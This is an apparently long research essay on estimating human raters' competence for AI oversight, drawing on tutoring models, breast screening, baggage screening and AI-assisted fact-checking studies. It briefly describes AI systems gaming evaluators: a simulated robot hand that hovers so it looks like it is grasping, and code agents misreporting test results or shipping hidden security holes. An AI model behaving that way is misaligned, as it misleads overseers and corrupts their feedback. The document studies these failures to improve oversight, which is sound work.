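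Brown and VanLehn add that a person must be able to do enough problems in one session for a systematic error to show. They thought the approach might extend to operating reactors or controlling air traffic. A session should have room for reviewing one short change, but fitting in an audit of a week of an AI agent's actions would be much harder.

### Broken principles and revealing actions

A bug library needs an entry for every wrong procedure. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* distinguishes procedural bugs from misconceptions, and proposes that errors due to misconceptions can be viewed as violations of a subject's principles. Constraint-based models, which the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed in the early 1990s, similarly describe what a correct solution must satisfy rather than the ways of getting it wrong. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and another that the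 solution must then meet. One for Ana might be that if a change inserts user text into a database command, she must reject it.

Constraints are much easier to write than bugs, since a subject has far fewer principles than ways to break them. But Ana would break this constraint whether she lacked the skill, had the wrong rule or believed a false summary, so the violation doesn't show which of these is true. The model identifies the principle to explain to her, which is often enough for a tutor, but an employer that wants to predict her next mistake would also need to know the cause.

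Anna Rafferty and colleagues developed a method, often called Bayesian inverse planning, that uses a person's actions as well as their answers. It assumes that people choose actions that they expect to achieve their goal, given what they believe about how those actions work. A program can then reason backwards from the actions to the beliefs:

P(belief given actions) ∝ P(belief) × P(actions given belief)

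The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the last term by working out how good each action would look to someone with that belief. It assumes that people are more likely to choose actions that look better to them, but that they sometimes make mistakes. In laboratory experiments with a simple environment, the method inferred people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did.

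Ana's log of opened files might support the same kind of inference. Suppose a reviewer who believes the summaries skips the file containing the query 80% of the time, and one who doubts them skips it 20% of the time. If Ana skips it in three changes, the odds that she believes the summaries rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which takes even odds to a probability of about 98%. But a tired reviewer who doubts the summaries may also skip the file, say 70% of the time. Compared with that explanation, the three skips raise the odds that Ana believes the summaries by a factor of only about 1.5. Inverse planning assumes that the person is pursuing the goal, so anyone who applies it to paid raters has to include low effort among the possible explanations.

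### Diagnosis by language models

Writing a bug library for subtraction alone took years. Researchers now use language models to propose misconceptions. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), GPT-4o received quiz questions, students' answers and transcripts of lecture videos, and produced possible misconceptions with its reasoning for each. A teacher would still have to check whether the students held them.

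*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) compared such hypotheses with the judgement of human tutors. The study used 922 online conversations between a tutor and a pupil about a maths question, and kept only cases where the tutor thought a particular misconception was at least 75% likely. The tutors used 546 different misconception labels, most of them only once. In the new system, one language model writes a short description of the misconception, a search program finds labels with similar wording, and a language model re-ranks the best candidates. None of the misconceptions in the test set appeared in the training set.

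Re-ranking by Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the tutor's label to first place in 73 of 229 cases. That figure measures how much re-ranking helped, not the accuracy of the whole system. When Claude chose directly from the full list of 546 labels, it put the right one first less often than a keyword-matching program did. For comparison, Mitton and colleagues report that models which use only past answers to predict which option a pupil will choose often plateau at 65–70% accuracy.

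In one of their examples, two diagnoses differ only slightly. A pupil, David, gave 14 as the value of 7². The tutor labelled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14, but asking him for 7³ could have shown which he was using, because doubling would still give 14 and multiplying by the exponent would give 21. Other predictions were further off despite similar wording. The system confused pupils who take a line's gradient to be its horizontal change with pupils who take it to be the point where the line crosses the vertical axis.

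Language models are also uneven at predicting which mistakes people make. The freely downloadable models that Worden and colleagues tested identified the most common wrong answer to a multiple-choice question 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% by chance. When they had to identify the least common wrong answer, they scored 15 percentage points below chance. Stronger models may do better, but an employer that uses a model to predict raters' misconceptions should check the predictions against the raters' actual verdicts.

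A language model could read raters' written reasons in much the same way. If Ana approves an unsafe query and writes "quotes are stripped, so the input is clean", her employer can learn from that sentence a rule that would otherwise take several verdicts to find. There seems to be no published test of this on people who rate AI outputs. The most encouraging evidence is from a study of tutors by Thomas and colleagues, in which the tutors' written responses predicted their later work better than their multiple-choice answers did.

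Raters' reasons would often be harder to diagnose than the tutoring conversations, because a tutor asks follow-up questions and a rater in a hurry writes only "looks fine". A rater may also decide first and think of a reason afterwards, or have an AI assistant write the reason. And if the diagnosing model has the same misconception as Ana, it will not detect the error in her reason.

The employer can guard against some of this by requiring each diagnosis to make a testable prediction. If the proposed diagnosis is that Ana trusts any query without quotation marks, the model should also predict that she will approve the second version of the change in the table above and reject the third. Her verdicts can then confirm or refute the diagnosis, even if she came up with her stated reason after deciding.

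### Feedback on something that did not happen

Even a rater with every relevant skill can be wrong about what an AI system did, and checking doesn't always correct the belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people research online to check long answers from GPT-4. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. After the research, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. So Ana might open the right file and still read it as confirming the summary.

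An employer could try to correct the evaluator's belief. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead proposes estimating what she believes happened and applying her feedback to that.

They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball, and give each feature a strength. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature. The true value of a piece of behaviour is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is really present:

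true value = Σ (actual strength × value of the feature)

The evaluator can't always see the actual strengths, so the feedback depends on the believed ones:

feedback = Σ (believed strength × value of the feature)

The values are the same in both sums, so a developer who knows the believed strengths can treat each piece of feedback as an equation and solve for the values.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. Let grasping have a value of 1 and hovering a value of 0. The hand is hovering, but the evaluator believes with strength 1 that it is grasping the ball and with strength 0 that it is hovering, so the feedback is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

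Ordinary RLHF would credit this 1 to what the hand really did, so the robot would learn to hover. With the belief model, the developer instead writes

1 × (value of grasping) + 0 × (value of hovering) = 1

and concludes that grasping is worth 1. The approval was a mistake about the video, but it was accurate evidence of what the evaluator wanted.

### What the feedback leaves open

The equation doesn't determine the value of hovering, because the term for hovering is multiplied by zero. Hovering could be worth 0 or 5, and the evaluator would have given the same feedback. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. A camera at the side would resolve it here, because the evaluator would see the hand hovering and give 0, which provides the missing equation.

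The evaluator's values can be recovered even if the evaluator is wrong about every video. Suppose that after watching video from one camera, the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.8 to grasping and 0.2 to hovering, and gives feedback of 0.8. With another camera, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the feedback is 0.5. The hand was hovering both times, so both beliefs are wrong. But only values of 1 for grasping and 0 for hovering would produce both feedback scores.

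In general, the ambiguity disappears if scaling and adding the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations can produce every combination of features that can really occur. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. In practice, the beliefs also need to differ clearly from one another. If the second camera had led to beliefs of 0.79 and 0.21, an error of 0.01 in one piece of feedback would change the estimated difference between grasping and hovering by one point.

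Ana's blind spot fits the same scheme. Say working code is worth 3 to her and a security hole is worth −5, so a change that works but contains a hole is worth −2. If she doesn't notice the hole, she gives the change 3. If she never notices a hole, her feedback contains no information about how bad holes are, and no belief model can recover it. But she might recognise a hole when someone shows her a simple example, and give that example −2. The developer could then work out that she values a hole at −5 and correct her score for the first change from 3 to −2, without teaching her anything.

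A learner model might supply some of the believed strengths. Suppose it correctly estimates that Ana notices 10% of the security holes in ordinary changes. She would rate working changes with holes 2.5 on average, compared with 3 for those without, and dividing the gap of −0.5 by 0.1 gives the correct value of a hole, −5. If the learner model wrongly put her chance of noticing at 20%, the developer would conclude that a hole lowers a change's value by only 2.5, which leaves a working change with a hole worth 0.5. The developer would then slightly reward the AI system for working changes that contain security holes.

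A more basic difficulty is that the developer has to know a change contains a hole before correcting its score. The method separates what Ana wants from what she can see, but someone or something else has to find what she missed.

### Covering

Nobody can list the exact features that a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A substitute belief model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of values and resulting feedback that is compatible with the true model. If the substitute is also complete, the developer can use it instead and still recover the evaluator's values.

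Roughly, a model covers the evaluator's model when weighted sums of its features reproduce the evaluator's features, in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs about each observation. For example, the evaluator may think in terms of "the hand has the ball", while the model has separate features for contact with each finger and for the ball's height. The model can still cover the evaluator's if some weighted sum of these features matches the evaluator's single one. So the developer can include more features than the evaluator uses, but each extra feature may add an unknown value, and the developer then needs a wider variety of beliefs to determine them all.

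Lang and Forré suggest that the features could come from inside a large AI model. Interpretability researchers have found that they can use similar scaling and adding to translate a language model's internal activity into concepts people understand. A developer might adapt such a model so that its internal features mimic what an evaluator would believe after seeing the same evidence.

All of this work is theoretical. Lang and Forré prove theorems and analyse small conceptual examples, and they describe their proposal to use AI models as preliminary. It is not yet known whether anyone can estimate a real rater's beliefs accurately enough for the equations to help.

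### Errors that nobody has listed

One objection to all these methods is that they can diagnose only the errors their designers thought of. Brown and VanLehn acknowledge that their catalogue explains a pupil's errors as a combination of bugs specified in advance. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half of the children analysed. Subtraction is a short procedure that researchers have studied for decades, so a library of security misconceptions would probably miss more.

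Repair theory was partly an attempt to escape this limit. It generated 33 procedures by removing rules from the correct procedure and applying general-purpose repairs. When Brown and VanLehn first tested it in September 1979, researchers had observed 16 of the 33 in pupils. By December they had observed 21, so the theory had predicted errors before anyone had catalogued them. However, it accounted for less than a quarter of the 89 bugs in the catalogue by then. An extended version generated 43, but only with extra conditions chosen to fit the data, so Brown and VanLehn left it out of the theory.

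Language models can describe misconceptions that nobody has listed, which is an advance. The test by Mitton and colleagues only partly measures this ability. The misconceptions in the test set were new to the trained models, but their labels were among the candidates from which the system chose its final answer. A rater's misconception would be harder to identify if no tutor or engineer had named it.

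A library can still help people find errors that are missing from it. Brown and VanLehn used DEBUGGY to search large numbers of pupils' tests for wrong answers that no known bug explained. They studied these by hand and added the new bugs they found. After several thousand tests, new bugs had become rare. Ana's employer could look for recurring mistakes that fit none of its explanations and ask a security engineer to examine them.

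The sorting worked because every subtraction problem has a known answer, so errors could be detected even when they couldn't be explained. If Ana approves work with a kind of flaw that nobody at the company can recognise, the company records her approval as correct and the engineer has no error to examine.

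## Finding judgements whose right answer is known

Knowledge tracing and diagnosing misconceptions both need verdicts that somebody has marked right or wrong. Ana's employer could get them from five sources.

| Source | Cost | Competence it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions: an expert marks real outputs | Expert time for every item | Judging anything the expert can't judge, or gets wrong in the same way as the rater |
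| Planted flaws: someone adds a flaw to a good output | Writing each flaw, and the rater's time | Recognising flaws that nobody thought to plant |
| Checkable results: someone runs the code or looks up the fact | Often only computing time | Judging qualities that don't show when the code runs, such as how hard it will be to maintain |
| Later verdicts: the employer waits for a bug report or an attack | Months or years of delay, and any harm in the meantime | Spotting flaws that never come to light |
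| Repeated items: the rater judges the same output twice | One extra judgement per item | Getting the answer right, since a rater can be consistently wrong |

Running the code is especially useful for assessing how well Ana spots misreported tests. Her employer can rerun the tests for every change she reviews, compare the results with what the AI system reported, and mark all her verdicts on misreported tests. The shortage of marked items therefore mostly affects estimates of her other skills.

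Later events reveal some kinds of mistake more readily than others. If Ana approves a change with a security hole, an attacker may eventually find it. If she rejects a change, nobody runs it, and her employer never learns whether she was right. The reverse is true in breast screening, where specialists read X-rays of mostly healthy women. A woman with a suspicious X-ray gets further tests, so false alarms come to light quickly, but a missed cancer may not appear until a later screening. *Look how far we have come* estimates that audits can take several years to gather enough data to classify a reader's performance. In that time, Ana's employer would probably replace the AI system several times.

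### Expert marks and repeated questions

Gold questions work best when the expert's mark rests on something firmer than opinion, such as a biopsy. PERFORMS, a British self-assessment scheme for people who read breast X-rays, uses sets of difficult cases. *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014) reports three rounds in which about 700 readers each judged 120 cases. On average, the readers detected 82%, 86% and 93% of the cancers. They may have improved, or the later cases may have been easier. Similarly, an employer that gives Ana one set of gold questions in March and another in June can't tell whether she has improved unless it knows how hard the questions are.

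Preferences are harder to mark, because a careful rater and a careful expert may disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges some items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose careful people choose the first of two answers 75% of the time. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert on 62.5% of such items, and one who guesses on one item in five agrees on 60%. The expert would have to mark many items to tell these raters apart. For three of four real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 items per rater. They point out that a company that could afford so many expert judgements could hire the experts to do the rating.

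They recommend repeated items instead. If a careful rater gives the same answer twice 95% of the time, one who guesses on every fifth item will do so 86% of the time. The gap is now 9 percentage points instead of 2.5, and nobody has to pay an expert. But the method measures only care. If Ana believes that removing quotation marks makes any query safe, she will approve the same unsafe query again next week and get full marks for consistency. (A company can also infer likely answers from how raters agree with one another, though this fails when most of them share a mistake.)

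### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have planted flaws in ordinary work for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A message then tells the security officer whether they caught or missed the false threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The system also records the share of false threats each officer catches. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

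Officers usually catch 80–90% of the projected threats, but some don't look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 images from a European airport where the catch rate was 88%. The sample included extra images in which the threat had been missed. After a correction for this, 34% of images showed a visual fault or an unrealistic scenario. Officers often complained that threats appeared where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

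Bag images with more clutter or a harder-to-recognise threat were less likely to look unrealistic. The easiest images may therefore be the least realistic, and if so, a high catch rate overstates how well officers would do against a real smuggler. Software that plants flaws in code could produce similarly unrealistic test items, such as an unsafe database query in a change meant only to correct the spelling in a help page.

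It is unclear how well catch rates measure an officer's competence. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, describes their reliability and validity as poorly researched and unconfirmed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, far above the 10–20% for projected threats. These figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much projection overstates the officers' performance.

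Poor records have made the question harder to answer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that some airports had not sent their projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. GAO also reported that the US Transportation Security Administration considered the pass rates from one programme of covert tests unreliable. In these tests, role players try to get past security, and the results might otherwise have provided an independent check.

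### Why people miss rare flaws

A test with many realistic flaws can still give the wrong miss rate, because people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the classic laboratory experiment, in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

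In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the same effect among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They added the cases so slowly that cancers still made up only about 1% of the total. None of the radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was a study.

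The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference could have been due to chance. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

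Suppose Ana's miss rates differed as much as the radiologists' did. If her employer tested her on a set in which half the changes were flawed, it would expect her to miss 12 of every 100 flawed changes at work, but she would actually miss 30. An auditor of AI agents might be in a worse position, because flaws might occur in far fewer than one case in a hundred. UK AISI lists the biases that come from such imbalance, and ways to reduce them, among its open research problems.

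*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became much more reluctant to report a target (in rater terms, more lenient), but there was no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from everything else. So if Ana misses security holes because they are rare, another security course will probably not help much. The average shift may be smaller than it looks, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

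Feedback after every judgement was associated with a larger shift. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, people mostly learn from such feedback that they were right to report nothing. But in other experiments they describe, people classified items one at a time without feedback and did the opposite, stretching a category to include borderline cases as it became rarer. Ana gets little feedback, so she might start rejecting harmless changes instead of missing flawed ones. The studies in the meta-analysis all used visual searches, so they don't show which way a code reviewer would drift.

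### Planted flaws change what people notice

One remedy is to plant enough flaws that they no longer seem rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on students looking for a letter T among Ls. Each student judged 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after they answered. This raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms.

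In a later experiment, the students got no feedback, and the extra displays still improved their detection of the target that appeared most often in those displays. Becker and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from the impression that targets were common.

The improvement did not spread to other targets. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but the planted displays contained only one of these letters, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking suggested that students were less likely to overlook the target planted most often because they looked first at shapes that resembled it.

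If Ana's employer plants only unsafe database queries, she may get better at finding them but still miss misreported test results as often as before. Her measured miss rate would fall, and her employer might conclude that her reviewing had improved in general. Letters are much simpler than code. Becker and colleagues also think varied examples from one broad category might help people notice the whole category, but they haven't tested this.

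There are other reasons to be cautious about planting flaws to improve detection. The students in these experiments raised almost no false alarms, so there was little chance to see whether planting flaws would cause more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier method, which inserted a burst of displays where targets were common, did increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not raise detection above what two people achieved by screening every case. An employer that already pays two reviewers per change may gain little from planting flaws beyond a measurement of how well its reviewers detect them.

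### How many items an estimate needs

Suppose the employer wants to know Ana's miss rate for one skill to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If her true miss rate is p, the number of flawed items it needs is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.1²

This gives 62 items per skill if she misses 20% of flaws and 96 if she misses half, or about 740 to 1,150 items for twelve skills. All these items must contain flaws, since changes without flaws show only how often she raises false alarms.

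At two marked verdicts a day, Ana would need between a year and a half and nearly two and a half years. Using natural flaws would require far more expert work. If one change in a hundred contains a particular flaw, an expert would have to mark about 6,200 changes to find 62 examples. If the employer instead planted flaws in one item in six, as Becker and colleagues did, Ana would see eight a day on top of her 40 ordinary changes. She could judge 740 in less than five months, but her workload would rise by a fifth. Somebody would also have to write 740 believable flaws, though other raters could use the same ones.

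The employer needs fewer items if it only wants to know whether Ana is good enough. Say a miss rate of 10% is acceptable and 30% is not. A test of fixed length would need about 39 items to keep the chance of wrongly failing her and the chance of wrongly passing her at 5% each. A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough would need 20 to 25 on average. Ana would pass after twelve catches in a row and fail after three misses in a row, while a mixed record would take longer.

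Choosing items adaptively can reduce the number needed further. Under the Rasch model, about 16 items that Ana has an even chance of getting right would measure her ability to within one logit. With easier items, which she would get right nine times out of ten, the same precision would take about 44. But the employer has to know each item's difficulty in advance. The result is also an estimate of her ability rather than her miss rate, so to predict how many real flaws she will miss, the employer must know how hard those flaws are.

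Pooling uses what the employer knows about other raters. Suppose they miss 20% of unsafe queries on average, and their individual miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Knowing this is equivalent to having already seen Ana miss 3 of 15 items, so the employer would need about 46 new items instead of 62. If Ana misses 8 of her first 10, though, the pooled estimate is (3 + 8) / (15 + 10) = 44%, while the estimate from her results alone is 80%. Pooling works well for typical raters but is slow to reveal an unusual one, who may be the person the employer most needs to find.

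Results on one skill can inform the estimate for another, but perhaps not by much. Khajah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between students' results on different skills, which would account for about 15% of the variation.

The employer needs far fewer verdicts from each rater if it wants to know how often the team as a whole misses one kind of flaw. The estimate still requires roughly 62 to 96 verdicts, but 20 raters could supply them with three to five each. It would expose a blind spot that they all share, which averaging their verdicts would not correct. The verdicts should cover many examples of the flaw, because any single example could be unusually easy to spot.

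### From work that someone can check to work that nobody can

However many items the employer collects, they all come from work that somebody can check. To rely on Ana's judgements of work that nobody can check, the employer has to assume that her competence carries over.

This assumption is most reasonable when cost is the only obstacle to checking. Suppose the company can afford to have a security team thoroughly examine one change in a hundred. If it picks those changes at random, after Ana has given her verdict, her accuracy on them is a fair estimate of her accuracy on all the changes the team could have judged. The estimate could be too high if the team picked changes that looked quick to check, because these may also be easier for Ana.

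The assumption is weaker when some kinds of flaw are easier to check than others. Suppose running the code exposes 70 of 100 flawed changes. Ana catches 90% of these and 40% of the other 30, or 75 in total, but her employer can measure only her 90% rate on the first group. Developers then train the AI system on whether its code runs correctly, and the first group shrinks from 70 to 10 while the other 30 remain. Ana now catches 9 of the 10 and 12 of the 30, or 21 of 40. Her overall catch rate has dropped from 75% to 53%, although she reviews as well as before and her measured rate is still 90%.

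Her employer could check for this by sorting its known-answer items by how long an expert took to settle them. If Ana misses about 15% of flaws whether the expert needed five minutes or three days, that is some reason to expect a similar rate on work that would take even longer. If she misses 5% of flaws in the quick items and 40% in the slow ones, her average would be a poor guide to her miss rate on harder work.

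No published study seems to have estimated the competence of AI raters on checkable outputs and then tested those estimates on outputs that were much harder to check. Research on breast screening has tested a smaller step, from performance in a test to performance at work. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave ten expert readers up to 200 X-ray examinations each that they had already judged in the clinic. The readers' new decisions agreed with their old ones at 0.69 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When another group read one set twice under identical test conditions, the figure was 0.77, so the change of setting made only a modest difference.

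The readers also seemed to detect more cancers in the test, though the increase was not statistically significant. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers chose the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had originally found and ten the reader had missed, though five of the ten sets had fewer missed ones. A good reader would find some of the missed cancers on a second attempt. But Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that nine radiologists did better, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies favoured the clinic because readers there had computer aids or extra images. Because results differ between studies, an employer can't correct a test score by subtracting a standard amount for test conditions.

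Test scores are also a poor way to rank individuals. Among 452 readers in England's screening programme, the correlation between cancer detection rates in tests and in real screening was only 0.18. Much of this weakness is probably due to chance variation in the real-life figures. A reader who screens 4,500 women over three years will find about 35 cancers, and chance alone could easily move that number by six in either direction, so even a perfect test couldn't predict it closely.

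Tests did better at identifying the weakest readers. English readers with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025), an international screening study, identified 2.7% of participants as having extremely low cancer detection in the test. Ana's employer could use known-answer items to decide whose work needs a second reviewer, and give little weight to small differences among everyone else.

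Researchers could test the larger step directly and fairly simply by giving general programmers two sets of code changes, one that the programmers can check by running the code and one that only security specialists can judge. The researchers would estimate each programmer's skills from the first set, predict which flaws that person will miss in the second, and compare the predictions with the specialists' findings. If the predictions were no better than assuming that everyone misses the average number of flaws, an employer would have good reason not to trust a rater with hard cases just because the rater did well on easy ones.

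## What an overseer understands alone and what an AI assistant supplies

An employer that doesn't trust its raters on hard cases can give them an AI assistant, as most methods of scalable oversight do. Ana's assistant might write a critique of each code change, answer her questions, or argue for approval and rejection in turn. If she then correctly rejects a flawed change, her verdict may show very little about what she would have noticed without help.

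Her employer needs to distinguish three quantities. Unaided competence is what she can judge correctly without an AI assistant. Assisted accuracy is the share of her verdicts that are right when she has the assistant. Retained understanding is what she can judge correctly alone after working with the assistant for a while, and it may be more or less than she started with.

### Two reviewers with the same score

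Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 flawed changes with the same assistant, which points out the flaw in 80 and misses it in 20.

| Flaws caught | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before using the assistant | 75% | 40% |
| With the assistant | 80% | 80% |
| With the assistant, where it points out the flaw | 81% | 100% |
| With the assistant, where it misses the flaw | 75% | 0% |
| Alone, a month later | 75% | 40% |

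Ben copies the assistant, and Ana almost ignores it. Ana should trust it more, because she would catch 95 of the 100 flaws if she accepted every correct warning and still looked for flaws herself where it gave none. Ben should trust it less and learn to find flaws himself. If a new AI system made mistakes that the assistant detected only half the time, Ben's score would fall to 50% and Ana's only to 78%. A learner model given only their assisted verdicts would rate them as equally competent.

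### How tutoring systems account for help

A pupil who asks a tutoring program for enough hints can finish almost any exercise, so most such programs count a request for help as a wrong answer. With the guess, slip and learning rates used earlier for Ana's two-way verdicts, a right answer would raise an estimate from 0.5 to 0.68, and a request for help would lower it to 0.25. Counting requests this way makes sense if pupils ask only when they are stuck. But Ana's assistant may comment on every change whether she asks or not, and a careful reviewer may read its critique even when she already knows the answer.

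A more flexible model is knowledge tracing with a separate set of rates for answers given with help. The difference between the guess rates with and without help measures the immediate effect of help on the answer, and the difference between the learning rates measures how much the help teaches. A hint that gives away the answer may have a large immediate effect but teach nothing.

For Ana, the guess and slip rates should also depend on whether the assistant is right. If a rater without the skill copies an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the guess rate is 0.8. With a slip rate of 0.1, each right verdict then multiplies the odds of skill by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Starting from a 30% chance of having the skill, and ignoring learning, the rater would need 33 right verdicts in a row to pass 0.95, compared with seven when working alone. A right verdict is far more informative when the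 assistant is wrong. Suppose a skilled rater is right 70% of the time in those cases and an unskilled one 10%. Each right verdict then multiplies the odds by seven, so two are enough to pass 0.95.

Estimates of these rates from ordinary records can mislead. Pupils ask for help mostly on exercises they can't do, so even useful hints often come before wrong answers. To separate the effect of help from the reasons people want it, the program has to give or withhold some help at random.

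Tutoring researchers also face what they call the assistance dilemma. Help prevents errors and saves time, but a pupil who always gets it may never practise the part that needs learning. A tutor can accept a wrong answer today if the pupil learns from it, but Ana's employer also wants today's verdict to be right. On known-answer items, the employer already has the right verdict, so it can withhold help without risking a wrong one. It would have to withhold help on some ordinary items too, or Ana would soon realise that a missing assistant means a test.

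### Judging AI answers with and without help

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2024 to write critiques of code, fits this pattern. It outperformed individual people, but people who used it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

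The kind of help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which crowd workers checked whether single sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 70 people for each. They focused on 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident and was right about only 60.5% of them.

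Showing people the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% without help to 86% on sentences where the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy to 79% where the fact-checker was right and did not detectably reduce it where the fact-checker was wrong (64%, compared with 61.5% without help). This was the only kind of help that improved overall accuracy. A short debate, with the fact-checker's arguments for both verdicts, made no difference whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the debate because there was so much to read.

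*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Showing people an AI model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been chance. Both studies split assisted accuracy by whether the AI was right, as the table for Ana and Ben does, but they report group averages, which can't show whether everyone relied on the AI a little too much or a few people copied it every time.

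### The confirmation-bias experiments

Recchia and colleagues ran the two experiments mentioned earlier to test whether simple kinds of help would let non-specialists judge answers from an AI they knew was usually right.

In the smaller experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, slightly below the model's 75%. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

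Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, the person had caught it contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Only these 40 are good evidence of skill at oversight, but a record of right and wrong answers wouldn't distinguish them from the other 32. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false claims were consistent.

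The larger experiment used 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions in similar subjects over several weeks. They stated how likely each option was, read a long answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. This research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 74%, while always agreeing with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts judged only about 40% of its questions likely to be useful.

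Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the assisted groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. If every question were equally hard, chance alone would give the scores of equally able people a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the assisted scores give little evidence that some people were better than others. The unassisted group was small and not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that advice can hide the differences a learner model is meant to find.

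### Gains from knowledge the model lacked

Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in an earlier experiment, published in 2022. People who discussed hard questions with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on factual questions, people sent the model fewer messages before a right answer (4.5 on average) than before a wrong one (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers think many people may have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer, and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

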